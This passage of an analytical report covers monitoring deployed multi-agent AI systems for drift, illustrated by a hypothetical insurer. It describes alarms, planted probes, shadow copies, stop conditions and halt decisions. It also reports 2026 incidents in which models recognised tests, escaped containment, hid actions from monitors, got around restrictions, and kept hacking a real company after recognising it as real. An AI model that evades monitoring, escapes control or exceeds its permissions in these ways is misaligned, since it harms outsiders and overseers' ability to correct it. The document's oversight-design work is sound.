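The anytime-valid test took a median of 498 items to detect the subtle switch and 120 to detect a larger artificial shift. On a second dataset, it detected the switch in only 83% of runs. The repeated test raised its alarm before the change in 16 of the 60 runs, so its detection rate means little.

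Li calls the repeated test the industry default but presents no survey of company practice. The experiment used scores for chat answers and summaries, so it shows that the method can work on the output of language models, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on agents' actions.

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tests to stop a single agent's run when it seems likely to fail. On a coding agent, its monitor saved 34.46% of the tokens and wrongly stopped 13.64% of the runs that needed no intervention. The monitor's guarantee assumes that future runs resemble past ones, both among runs that need intervention and among those that don't. Behavioural drift can break this assumption, so a deployer can't rely on such a monitor alone to detect drift over weeks.

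### Alarms at the first occurrence

Some harms are too rare to monitor with any test of rates. If an agent sent a payment to a stranger's account once in a million claims, the insurer would expect one case in just under three years. The cumulative-sum test would take about 24 years to detect a tripling of that rate. Even a published count may not give a usable rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test in which Anthropic reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Because the model answered each prompt five times, readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

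For such events, one case should be enough. This follows from the cumulative-sum test itself, where each event adds the logarithm of its new rate divided by its baseline rate. If the baseline rate is close to zero, a single event takes the sum past any reasonable threshold. An event belongs on the list if it should never happen in correct operation, if it could cause serious or irreversible harm, and if software can recognise it reliably. The insurer's list might include these:

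- a payment to an account that belongs neither to the claimant nor to an approved firm
- a change by an agent to its own permissions, the logs or the fraud check
- the use of login details that nobody gave to the agent
- a message through a channel that the insurer has not approved
- any action after a stop signal

Attempts that the software blocks should count too, because the next attempt may succeed. An alarm on the first unapproved message at OpenAI would have sounded on 12 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A skipped fraud check does not belong on the list, because it already happens ten times a day at release, but a skipped check on a very large claim might belong there.

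An alarm triggered by a harmful act can come too late. In *SafetyDrift*, a monitor that looked for dangerous commands caught only 44.7% of violations, often because the agent had already passed the point where someone could prevent the harm. An agent can also drift without breaking a rule against specific actions. In a simulation in *From Admission to Invariants* (2026), a program standing in for a language model gradually moved from safe tools to borderline ones. The rules against forbidden tools never triggered, while a measure of distance from the baseline detected the change after an average of 126 steps. The insurer therefore needs alarms for both harmful acts and drift from the baseline.

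### Should a regulator set the thresholds?

A deployer that sets its own thresholds has a reason to set them high, because every alarm takes staff time and may interrupt the service. This matters most when the harm falls on others, as when the insurer's agents wrongly refuse claims. If they miss fraud, the insurer loses its own money. A uniform threshold would stop companies from setting theirs too high or raising it after an unwelcome alarm, and would help small firms without statisticians. If every insurer had to report the same rare events, a regulator could see patterns across 100 companies that no single company could see.

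A single limit would work badly for rates, however. Suppose a regulator required an alarm whenever more than 3% of a day's checks were skipped. An insurer with 1,000 claims a day and a true skip rate of 1% would almost never have a false alarm. An insurer with the same rate but 50 claims a day would exceed the limit with just two skipped checks, which would happen by chance about every 11 days. Normal rates also differ between kinds of work. In *SafetyDrift*, agents broke safety rules in 3% to 4% of system administration and debugging runs, but they did so in every run that combined research with communication.

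How a company calculates its baseline can matter as much as the alarm limit. In a simulation in *Recursive Governance* (2026), three healthy agents scored more than 20% above the limit with one baseline method and at least 17% below it with another. If a regulator fixed only the limit, companies could choose the method that kept them under it. They could also let their agents drift to just below a known limit.

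Uniform rules make more sense for first-occurrence alarms, because a payment to a stranger's account is as wrong at a small insurer as at a large one. For rates, a regulator could instead limit the harm a change may cause before the alarm sounds. If the limit were 25,000 euros, the insurer could not keep auditing 50 claims a day at h = 11.5, because it would lose 28,000 euros before it noticed the rise in careless checks. It could lower h to 8.5 or audit more claims, as long as it recorded its choice and its baseline before monitoring began.

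## Testing a system while it is in use

The hypothetical insurer's daily figures count the fraud checks the orchestrator skipped, but they do not measure whether the completed checks still catch fraud. The insurer can test this with a live probe, which is a test case with a known right answer that a deployer submits to the system while it is in use. For example, the insurer could submit a made-up fraudulent claim among the day's real ones and see by evening whether the fraud check caught it, rather than wait months for real fraud to surface.

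Live probes take work and can do damage, so a deployer needs a reason to use them on a system that has already passed a thorough sandbox test.

### Why a sandbox test is not enough

There are four main objections to relying on a sandbox. First, agents that are safe alone may not form a safe system. Second, some failures appear only after many rounds of interaction, and Reid and colleagues warn that question-and-answer tests generally miss them. Third, the system keeps changing after the test. Fourth, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

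A defender of sandbox tests could reply that the deployer should run the whole system for longer and then release it in stages. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), on software that chooses how agents handle a task, describes a staged release. The deployer first replays past tasks offline, then lets the new software make decisions that nobody carries out. Next, the new software handles low-risk tasks under strict limits, and finally the deployer compares it with the old software on randomly assigned work. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, recommends a similar step called a "canary", a small live trial that the operator checks before going further. For the insurer, this trial might cover ten broken-window claims a day.

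This reply deals with the first two objections, but it requires a lot of computing. A simulation of six months at the insurer would process 180,000 claims and take 30,000 hours of computing, as much as the live system uses in that time. One run would not be enough, because the same starting state can lead to different outcomes, as Reid and colleagues point out. The insurer would also have to simulate the days in order, because the notes from one day affect the next.

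No test before release can cover a model update that the supplier has not yet made. Staged release doesn't solve this, because the system keeps changing after the last stage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) ranks tests from those on stored data up to small, reversible live actions, and argues that a deployer should claim nothing beyond the highest level it has tested. Restricting what agents can do doesn't replace testing during use. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that relying on restrictions alone means assuming that someone can predict the failures.

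Simulations have improved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers repeated the count on real traffic after release. When a rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

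The simulation predicted the size of the changes less well. One form of cheating was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4's real traffic as predicted, apparently because the simulated environment differed from the real one. For that model, the simulation was on average no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also generated only one reply per conversation, so it could not show how agents adapt to each other over weeks.

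### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a version of OpenAI's o3 model increasingly wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended. The share of these tests with such a remark rose from 2% to 20.6% during training that aimed only to improve the model's abilities. Schoen and Nitishinskaya repeat these figures in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog. They also examined replies from a different model in real ChatGPT traffic and confirmed reasoning about graders or oversight in only about 0.03% of them.

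Newer measurements suggest that models have become better at recognising tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mix of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly.

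Models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic reports of Claude Mythos 5 in its June 2026 system card. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and real ones. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

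A model that recognises a test may behave better, worse or about the same. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But in several of the tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe, the model misbehaved about as often as before, or more often, while it reasoned more about oversight. A model might behave worse in a test because it expects its actions to have no consequences.

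Live probes have the same weakness if agents can recognise them. Suppose the fraud-check agent catches 90% of frauds when it suspects a test and 50% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80% of planted frauds but only 20% of real ones, it will catch 82% of the planted frauds and 58% of the real ones. The insurer would see only the 82% and conclude that nothing was wrong.

To check for this, the insurer can give a separate copy of the model a mix of planted and old real claims and ask it to identify the planted ones. A score near 0.5, about what guessing would give, would be reassuring. The planted claims should not all come from one language model. In *EvalDetectBench*, differences in which model had written the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations seemed. Old fraudulent claims with new names, dates and amounts would be harder to recognise as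 planted.

### Replaying old cases

Few published results show how well live testing works on agents. *AlphaEval* (2026) says that researchers have paid little attention to agents as companies actually use them, and it contributes a benchmark of 94 tasks from seven companies. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) comes closer, comparing real and simulated conversations for four deployed versions of an agent that handles card deliveries, but it does not establish that the simulated background systems behaved like the real ones. The case for the methods below therefore rests more on how they work than on measured success with agents.

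The simplest method is to replay a fixed set of cases on a schedule. The insurer stores 200 old claims with their documents and known correct outcomes. Every week, and after each change of model or tool, it runs them through the current system with the payment agent disconnected and compares the outcomes with those at release. It runs each claim several times because the outputs vary by chance. Since the claims never change, a difference can't be due to the weather or a new group of claimants.

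The set should include claims that went wrong before. OpenAI turned failures from internal use of a long-running model into tests, and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. It also advises making tests last as long as real runs. For the insurer, this means including claims that took many steps as well as simple ones.

Replay works less well when a case depends on the outside world. A car claim from January needs January's prices, but the price service returns today's. The insurer can record the service's original answers, but the recording will not help if the agent asks a new question. A fixed set of past claims also contains no new kinds of fraud. If the agents save notes during a replay, they may eventually learn the answers to the test cases.

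### Planting cases in real traffic

A planted case passes through the system under the same conditions as real work. For example, an insurer prepares a fraudulent claim, records the right answer where no agent can read it, and submits the claim through the normal website. Software blocks any payment at the last step. The insurer then records whether the fraud check caught the claim.

The number of planted frauds the insurer needs depends on the size of the fall it wants to detect. At release, a completed check catches a share p₀ = 80% of fraud. To notice a fall to p₁, the insurer needs about

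n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The factor 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. The factor 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. For a fall from 80% to 60%, n is about 29. The insurer would conclude that the catch rate had fallen if at least ten of the 29 planted frauds got through. This would happen about 5% of the time if the catch rate were still 80%, and about 79% of the time if it had fallen to 60%.

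| Catch rate falls from 80% to | Planted frauds needed | Time at ten a day | Extra fraud losses in that time (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | 3 days | 57,000 |
| 70% | 109 | 11 days | 108,000 |
| 75% | 419 | 42 days | 207,000 |

Small falls cost the insurer more than large ones before it notices them, because as the fall gets smaller, the number of probes needed to detect it grows faster than the daily loss shrinks. The insurer can also feed each result into a cumulative-sum test as it arrives, instead of waiting for a full batch.

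Planted claims that the insurer submits through the website test the whole chain, while complete records handed directly to the fraud-check agent test only that agent. If the agent catches 80% of the frauds it receives directly but the system catches only 60% of those submitted through the website, something goes wrong before the check, possibly because the intake agent leaves out the suspicious details.

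When a failure should never happen, even a long series of clean results is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose the insurer plants 300 claims designed to trick the system into paying a stranger, and none succeeds. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 planted claims with no failures. The bound also applies only to the kind of trick the insurer tried.

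### Running a shadow copy

A shadow copy receives the same real cases as the live system but can't act on them, and software records its decisions. Deployers often use one to test a new version. To detect drift, the insurer can instead keep a frozen copy of the release version, with the model, instructions and notes it had on the first day, and run it on today's claims alongside the live system.

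If the live system skips the fraud check on 3% of claims and the frozen copy skips it on 1% of the same claims, a change in the claims can't explain the difference. The comparison measures drift almost directly. Running a copy on every claim would double the 167 hours of daily processing, but a random sample of 100 claims would add only about 17 hours.

The comparison becomes less reliable once the two versions diverge. If the live agent asks the claimant for a receipt and the copy would have asked for a photograph, the copy never gets an answer to its question. The supplier may also withdraw the old model. A shadow copy can do some damage even though it makes no payments, since it creates a second set of sensitive claim records and sends extra queries to outside services. The software has to block the copy's messages and payments, because the agents might not follow an instruction not to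 act.

### Swapping one agent at a time

A shadow copy can show that the system has changed but not which agent caused the change. Suppose the skip rate for ordinary claims has risen to 5%, and the insurer suspects that the intake agent has learned to write short records that the orchestrator sends straight to payment. To test this, the insurer randomly picks two groups of 100 claims each day. The current intake agent writes the records for one group, and its release version writes them for the other.

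If the orchestrator skips 5% of checks in one group and 1% in the other, the increase depends on the new records. About 220 claims in each group are enough to detect a difference of this size, with the same error rates as before, so the insurer would have an answer in just over two days. If the rate stays at 5% in both groups, the orchestrator has probably changed on its own. The insurer can repeat its sandbox test of shared notes in the same way, by hiding the notes for one group of live claims.

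The groups need separate notes while the test runs, or what the agents learn in one group will affect the other. Briefly swapping in the old intake agent shows what keeps the pattern going now, but not how it began. The swap can also harm claimants if the old agent lacks a later improvement, so the insurer should start with small claims whose outcome it can easily correct.

### Introducing faults at handoffs

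Live tests can also show whether agents notice when something goes wrong between them. Reid and colleagues suggest making a sub-agent unavailable, delaying a response, corrupting a message or returning contradictory results, then measuring whether the system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers. The insurer could delete the field that records a completed fraud check from a planted claim. The payment agent should then refuse to pay. If it orders the transfer anyway, the rule requiring the check is not being enforced at that handoff.

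*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends such controlled faults because real incidents are rare and costly. However, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* warns that controlled faults differ from faults that develop gradually or overlap. An agent that rejects an empty record might accept one that has become a little shorter every week. The insurer can therefore cut planted records to three quarters, half and a quarter of their length, and find the length at which the fraud check starts to miss more fraud. If that length changes from month to month, the agents have become more or less dependent on complete records.

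A fault in a shared channel can also affect real work. For example, a delayed message might hold up every claim behind it. The software should therefore apply faults only to planted claims and remove each fault automatically after a set time.

### Planting errors for human reviewers

The people who check the agents' decisions also need testing, because the override rate alone can't show whether they still check them carefully. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors in the cases sent to reviewers for approval and measuring how many they catch. If reviewers overrule fewer decisions but still catch the planted errors, the agents have probably improved.

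Suppose ten reviewers at the insurer each handle 40 claims a day, and the insurer gives each of them one planted claim a day with a wrong payment. If they normally catch 80% of such errors, a fall to 60% would take three working days to detect across the group, but 29 for a single reviewer. The results are therefore better for judging the workload than for judging individuals. Each planted claim takes 12 minutes of a reviewer's time, or 2.5% of the day.

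When errors are taken from old claims, the insurer may not know the right answers. Reid and colleagues suggest having people assess those cases with enough time and resources, then comparing the result with what reviewers catch under their usual load. If unhurried reviewers catch 90% of the errors and busy ones 60%, adding staff would probably help more than new instructions. A second exercise gives reviewers a finished case and asks them to work out what happened and where someone could have stepped in. This tests whether people read the logs and whether they can understand them.

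The insurer should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not when. If it punished reviewers for missing them, they might start to look for signs of a planted claim instead of signs of fraud. Software also has to stop the payment if a reviewer approves a claim with a planted error.

### Probes that change the system or harm outsiders

Planted test claims could cause the drift they are meant to detect. If testers planted ten fraudulent claims a day, the insurer's agents would see 30 a day instead of 20. An agent that keeps notes might conclude that fraud has become more common and start to delay honest claims. It might also save a note that a repair firm named in a planted claim is suspicious, and that firm's real customers would then wait longer.

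To prevent this, the software can test each planted claim on a temporary copy of the agents' notes and discard the copy afterwards. The agents then work with their current memory but keep nothing from the test. The software has to hide the copy from the agents, because seeing it would reveal the test. Deleting individual notes later is less reliable, because another agent may already have repeated them in its own words.

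Tests can also harm people who have nothing to do with the system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Anthropic found the incidents only after the attack on Hugging Face led it to review 141,006 earlier test runs.

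In one test, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained login details and access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real. Anthropic tried to contact the affected organisations, and neither of the two it reached had noticed.

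Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false information in the prompts supports this view, but Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it recognised that the target was real. The runs were capability tests with the usual product safeguards switched off, not tests of a deployed system. Only six runs were involved, so someone who read 300 runs at random would have had about a 1.3% chance of finding any of the six.

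The insurer's planted claims could cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. An invented repair firm may share its name with a real one, and a made-up account number may belong to somebody. The insurer should use only accounts, phone numbers and email addresses that it controls, and have software block all others. It should also not tell its agents that some claims are tests. The Claude models treated real companies as part of an exercise because their prompts described one, and an assessment agent could make the same mistake with a real claimant.

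## When to restrict, reverse or halt a system

The insurer needs a stop condition, a rule fixed in advance that ties an observation to a restriction or a halt, because an alarm or a failed live probe does not stop payments by itself. A complete stop condition has five parts: the observation, the action, the person or mechanism with authority to carry it out, a safe state for the system to wait in, and a test the system must pass before it restarts.

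For the skipped fraud checks, the restriction could start when the cumulative sum reaches its threshold. The payment software then automatically refuses every transfer without a completed fraud check, and a duty manager also has the authority to order a full halt. Unchecked claims wait in a queue, neither paid nor rejected. The restriction ends when investigators have found the cause and the repaired orchestrator skips at most 15 checks in 1,000 trial claims. An orchestrator that skips 1% of checks, the rate at release, would pass that test about 95% of the time, and one that skips 3% would almost never pass.

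A written rule can have all five parts and still fail. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training at OpenAI used a gap in network filtering to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

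A deployer can look for such faults by triggering the stop from time to time. Thirty successful drills in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that the mechanism fails less than about 10% of the time, so the insurer also needs someone on duty who can stop the agents by hand and knows how.

### From slowing down to a full halt

| Action, from mildest to most severe | At the insurer | Main drawback |
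|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The system handles 300 claims a day instead of 1,000 | Each claim still goes through the faulty steps |
| Freeze learning | Agents can read their notes but not add to them | Bad notes stay in use |
| Withdraw a permission | The payment agent cannot pay without a completed fraud check | Agents may look for a way around it |
| Restore an earlier state | The insurer brings back older notes, prompts and workflow | Useful lessons disappear, and money already paid does not come back |
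| Isolate an agent | Staff take over the work of the assessment agent | Other agents may handle its absence badly |
| Halt everything | Staff process urgent claims by hand | Honest claimants wait |

The order is only approximate. The payment agent does little except initiate transfers, so withdrawing its permission to do so would stop most of the system's useful work.

Slowing the system reduces the harm in proportion. If the skip rate has risen to 3%, the insurer loses an extra 1,600 euros a day at full speed and 480 euros at 300 claims a day. Reid and colleagues also recommend slowing the system when human reviewers have more cases than they can examine properly. The system should then add delays or pause low-priority agents until the reviewers catch up.

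Withdrawing a permission works only if the software checks permissions each time an agent acts. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent on a long task would otherwise keep the permissions it had at the start.

Restoring an earlier state requires a copy that is known to be good, and when drift is slow, recent copies may not be. If selection for speed has raised the skip rate by one percentage point a month for a year, restoring last month's copy would lower it only from 13% to 12%. The insurer therefore has to keep the release version, even if it also saves a copy every night.

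Operators can isolate an agent very late when nobody has agreed on what should trigger it. In AI Village, the operators banned OpenAI's o3, which had made up the mailing list, but by their own account only after months of false information.

### Stopping many agents at once

An orchestrator can stop while the sub-agents it started keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that receives a stop signal passes it to its sub-agents, which pass it to theirs. If one agent in the chain has crashed, the signal may not reach the agents below it. A safer design is for the surrounding software to keep its own list of running agents and stop each one directly.

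Reid and colleagues add two measures that limit the damage even if the stop signal never arrives: a time limit after which each agent shuts down, and caps on the number of agents and the resources they use. Suppose the insurer allows ten copies of the payment agent, each running for at most 30 minutes and ordering at most one payment every ten minutes. If the stop signal reached none of them, they could order at most 30 payments, provided that they could not start replacements.

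Even one company can struggle to find everything that is running. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the halt that followed the alert of 19 July 2026. Responders shut down six software containers and removed 22 administrator accounts, all of which the models had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models. On 29 July, they found one more version, which had little traffic, and shut it down too.

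A halt can also leave work half done. If the payment agent stops after ordering a transfer but before recording it, the system may pay the same claim again after the restart. To prevent this, the software can give each payment a unique number and have the bank refuse any number it has already processed. It can also block transfers before stopping the other agents, so that no irreversible payment is made during the shutdown.

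Other agents may depend on the one that stops. If the insurer isolates the fraud-check agent, an orchestrator that treats a missing result as permission to go ahead would send every claim to payment without a fraud check. Outside the company, a repair firm's booking agent that gets no reply might repeat its request every few seconds or cancel the repair. A clear message that the service is suspended would help more than no reply.

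When agents belong to different organisations, no single organisation can stop them all. The insurer, for example, cannot turn off a claimant's AI assistant. In July 2026, Hugging Face could lock the intruding agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could stop them, and for several days neither company knew they were dealing with the same incident. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins. A company can shorten such delays by agreeing with its partners whom to call, at any hour, to have an agent stopped.

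### Whether to halt the claims system

Suppose the alarm for skipped checks goes off, and experience with earlier alarms suggests a 70% chance that the skip rate has really risen to 3%, at a cost of 1,600 euros a day. The investigation takes five days. If the insurer does nothing in the meantime, its expected loss is

0.7 × 1,600 × 5 = 5,600 euros

A full halt costs 4,000 euros a day, mostly for staff who process claims by hand. Forcing the fraud check on every claim costs 500 euros a day.

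| Response during the five days | Cost (euros) | Expected loss prevented (euros) | Net result (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | 20,000 | 5,600 | −14,400 |
| Forced fraud check | 2,500 | 5,600 | +3,100 |

The forced check is clearly better. A response is worthwhile if it costs less per day than the expected daily loss, here 1,120 euros. The length of the investigation does not affect the ranking, because it multiplies the costs and the expected loss equally. At a probability of 70%, a full halt would pay for itself only if the drift cost more than about 5,700 euros a day.

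The forced check would pay for itself if the alarm had at least a 31% chance of being real. If six out of seven alarms were false, the expected loss would be only 229 euros a day, too little to justify the check by itself. But the check would also stop about 800 euros a day of fraud among the ten claims that already went unchecked at release, which is a reason to make it permanent whatever the investigators find.

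While the restriction is in place, the software should record each time the orchestrator tries to skip a check. The restriction reduces the skip rate to zero, so without this record investigators can no longer see the behaviour they are trying to explain.

This calculation works because fraud losses are moderate, the insurer bears them itself, and they average out over many alarms. It fails when harm is irreversible. Suppose an alarm indicates that an agent may be publishing claimants' medical files. The insurer puts the chance at 0.1% and the damage at 10 million euros, which gives an expected loss of 10,000 euros. That is half the cost of a five-day halt, so by this calculation the insurer should let the agents carry on, even though publication could not be undone.

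But nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.3% chance, and at 0.3% the expected loss would be 30,000 euros, enough to justify the cost of the halt. The damage estimate is just as doubtful, because compensation cannot make the files secret again and the people harmed had no part in the decision. The insurer can reverse a mistaken halt at any time, unlike the publication of the files.

The halt can also be shorter than five days. A one-hour halt costs about 167 euros and may be long enough to find out whether any files have left the company. For irreversible harm, a short automatic halt followed by a human decision is therefore better than relying on an estimate of expected loss.

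### Knight Capital and the market's circuit breakers

A similar problem arose earlier in stock trading, because trading programs can lose money faster than people can react. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight, a large broker, failed to stop its own software on 1 August 2012.

A technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that no longer tracked how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over 460 million dollars, or roughly 10 million a minute.

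Knight had signs of the problem both before and after the market opened. Before the opening, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If these had built up in that account at an even pace, the account would have passed its limit in about a second.

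But the limit was not connected to any automatic stop, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight had also given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they searched for the error while the software kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, without knowing whether the earlier state was safe. This activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

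Knight could have built an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had one for some strategies. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under its market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's main findings.

The circuit breakers for the whole US stock market leave much less to judgement. If the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers another 15-minute pause, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The first two pauses do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. Everyone knows in advance how large a fall triggers each halt and how long the halt will last, and the rule covers all exchanges at once.

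Under these rules, trading resumes when the time is up, with no restart test. That suits a market in which investors need time to think, but the fault in the claims system would still be there 15 minutes later. A trigger based on an index also gives poor protection against an error like Knight's, which involved buying some stocks and selling others. A deployer therefore needs limits on each agent as well as on the whole system.

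### The AI companies' pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. The pauses mostly affected training and testing rather than products in use, but they show how companies decide to stop when stopping is expensive.

| OpenAI's pause | Trigger | Scope | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 19 July | The alert that led to the discovery of the Hugging Face attack | The hacking test, then all work with the research model involved | Separate approval for each kind of work, with restrictions and monitoring |
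| Announced 18 August | The attack, and signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning for two weeks, while the largest planned run stayed on hold | After stronger security measures |
| 20 September to 1 October | A model's contact with an outside chatbot | Training, testing and use with tools, for the most capable models | After repairs and further attempts to break the defences |

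By July, OpenAI had already taken another model offline, an internal one that worked on long tasks without supervision and had repeatedly got around its restrictions. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for withdrawing the model and reporting the problem openly, but objected that monitoring could not be a lasting solution for a model that keeps trying to escape. He wrote that a developer who only patches each new problem is "sitting on a time bomb".

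The restart of 6–7 July supports this objection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company closed one route and resumed its tests before it understood the wider significance of the message board, and that agents soon found another route. The SEC criticised Knight for the same mistake. After losing nearly 7.5 million dollars in October 2011 by mistakenly trading on test data, Knight fixed that error without asking whether other systems could also send faulty orders.

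OpenAI ran a broader test before restarting after the September pause. It set teams of agents to break out of the restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's statement that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI repaired these flaws and now trains its most capable models without any connection to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages instead. It will not resume training the model that contacted the chatbot, and plans to start again with a new run.

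OpenAI ended that training pause on 1 October, after repairs that included the monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The ban on internet access was still in place when OpenAI described its safety measures on 18 November. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not explained which improvements would justify lifting the ban.

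Outsiders could not check the restart when it happened, because OpenAI did not announce it until 22 days later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI also set its own standard for passing. It concluded that agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This standard does not specify how difficult a route must be to exploit before it is acceptable. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the independent reviewers METR and Redwood Research had discovered another flaw earlier in the year, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

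In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. It reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had since halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

### Fixed beforehand or chosen afterwards?

Only one of these triggers clearly resembles a condition that a company had set in advance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the August measures, one of which is early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking.

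The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. A rule about release was of little help there, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model. The framework's levels also measure models' capabilities, whereas the triggers in July and September were models' actions. OpenAI seems to have chosen the scope and length of each pause after the event. In September, it did at least announce the conditions for restarting before meeting them.

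By November, OpenAI had made more of this process routine by requiring a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and from there to customers. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions. This gives more people a say in a restart, but they all belong to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

### Binding rules or discretion

Binding rules are useful because the people deciding whether to halt a system must weigh a certain, immediate disruption against a harm that is only possible, and they may have spent months on the work they would interrupt. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the agents' message board and let the test continue. A rule that stopped any test after unapproved communication would have removed that choice. Applying a binding rule is also faster than holding a meeting, which matters when losses grow by the minute,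 and outsiders can check whether the rule was followed.

There is a good argument for discretion rather than automatic full halts when rates change gradually, because rules written in advance can be wrong in ways nobody foresees. Halting the claims system at every alarm would cost the insurer 20,000 euros each time to prevent an expected loss of 5,600 euros, and it might teach staff to raise the threshold or ignore the indicator. The argument is weaker against rules for events that should never happen. Nobody could have predicted the exact gap in OpenAI's network filtering, but the rule "stop if a model reaches the internet without permission" would have covered it.

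AI developers can also argue that if one company pauses and its rivals do not, the pause may only hand the lead to a less careful company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. According to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), a report by the news site Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

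This reasoning has some merit, since a pause that only changes which company builds a dangerous system first may not make anyone safer. But it makes the decision depend on rivals' progress, which has no bearing on whether a company can control its own models. A company that is behind or level with its rivals could continue with inadequate safeguards indefinitely, and its rivals could use the same excuse. A rule binding all of them would remove the disadvantage of pausing, but no company can impose one alone.

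Anthropic's pauses that summer show that a company may still stop some of its work without that pledge. But they were much narrower than a halt to development, so they do not show what the company would do if stopping meant falling behind.

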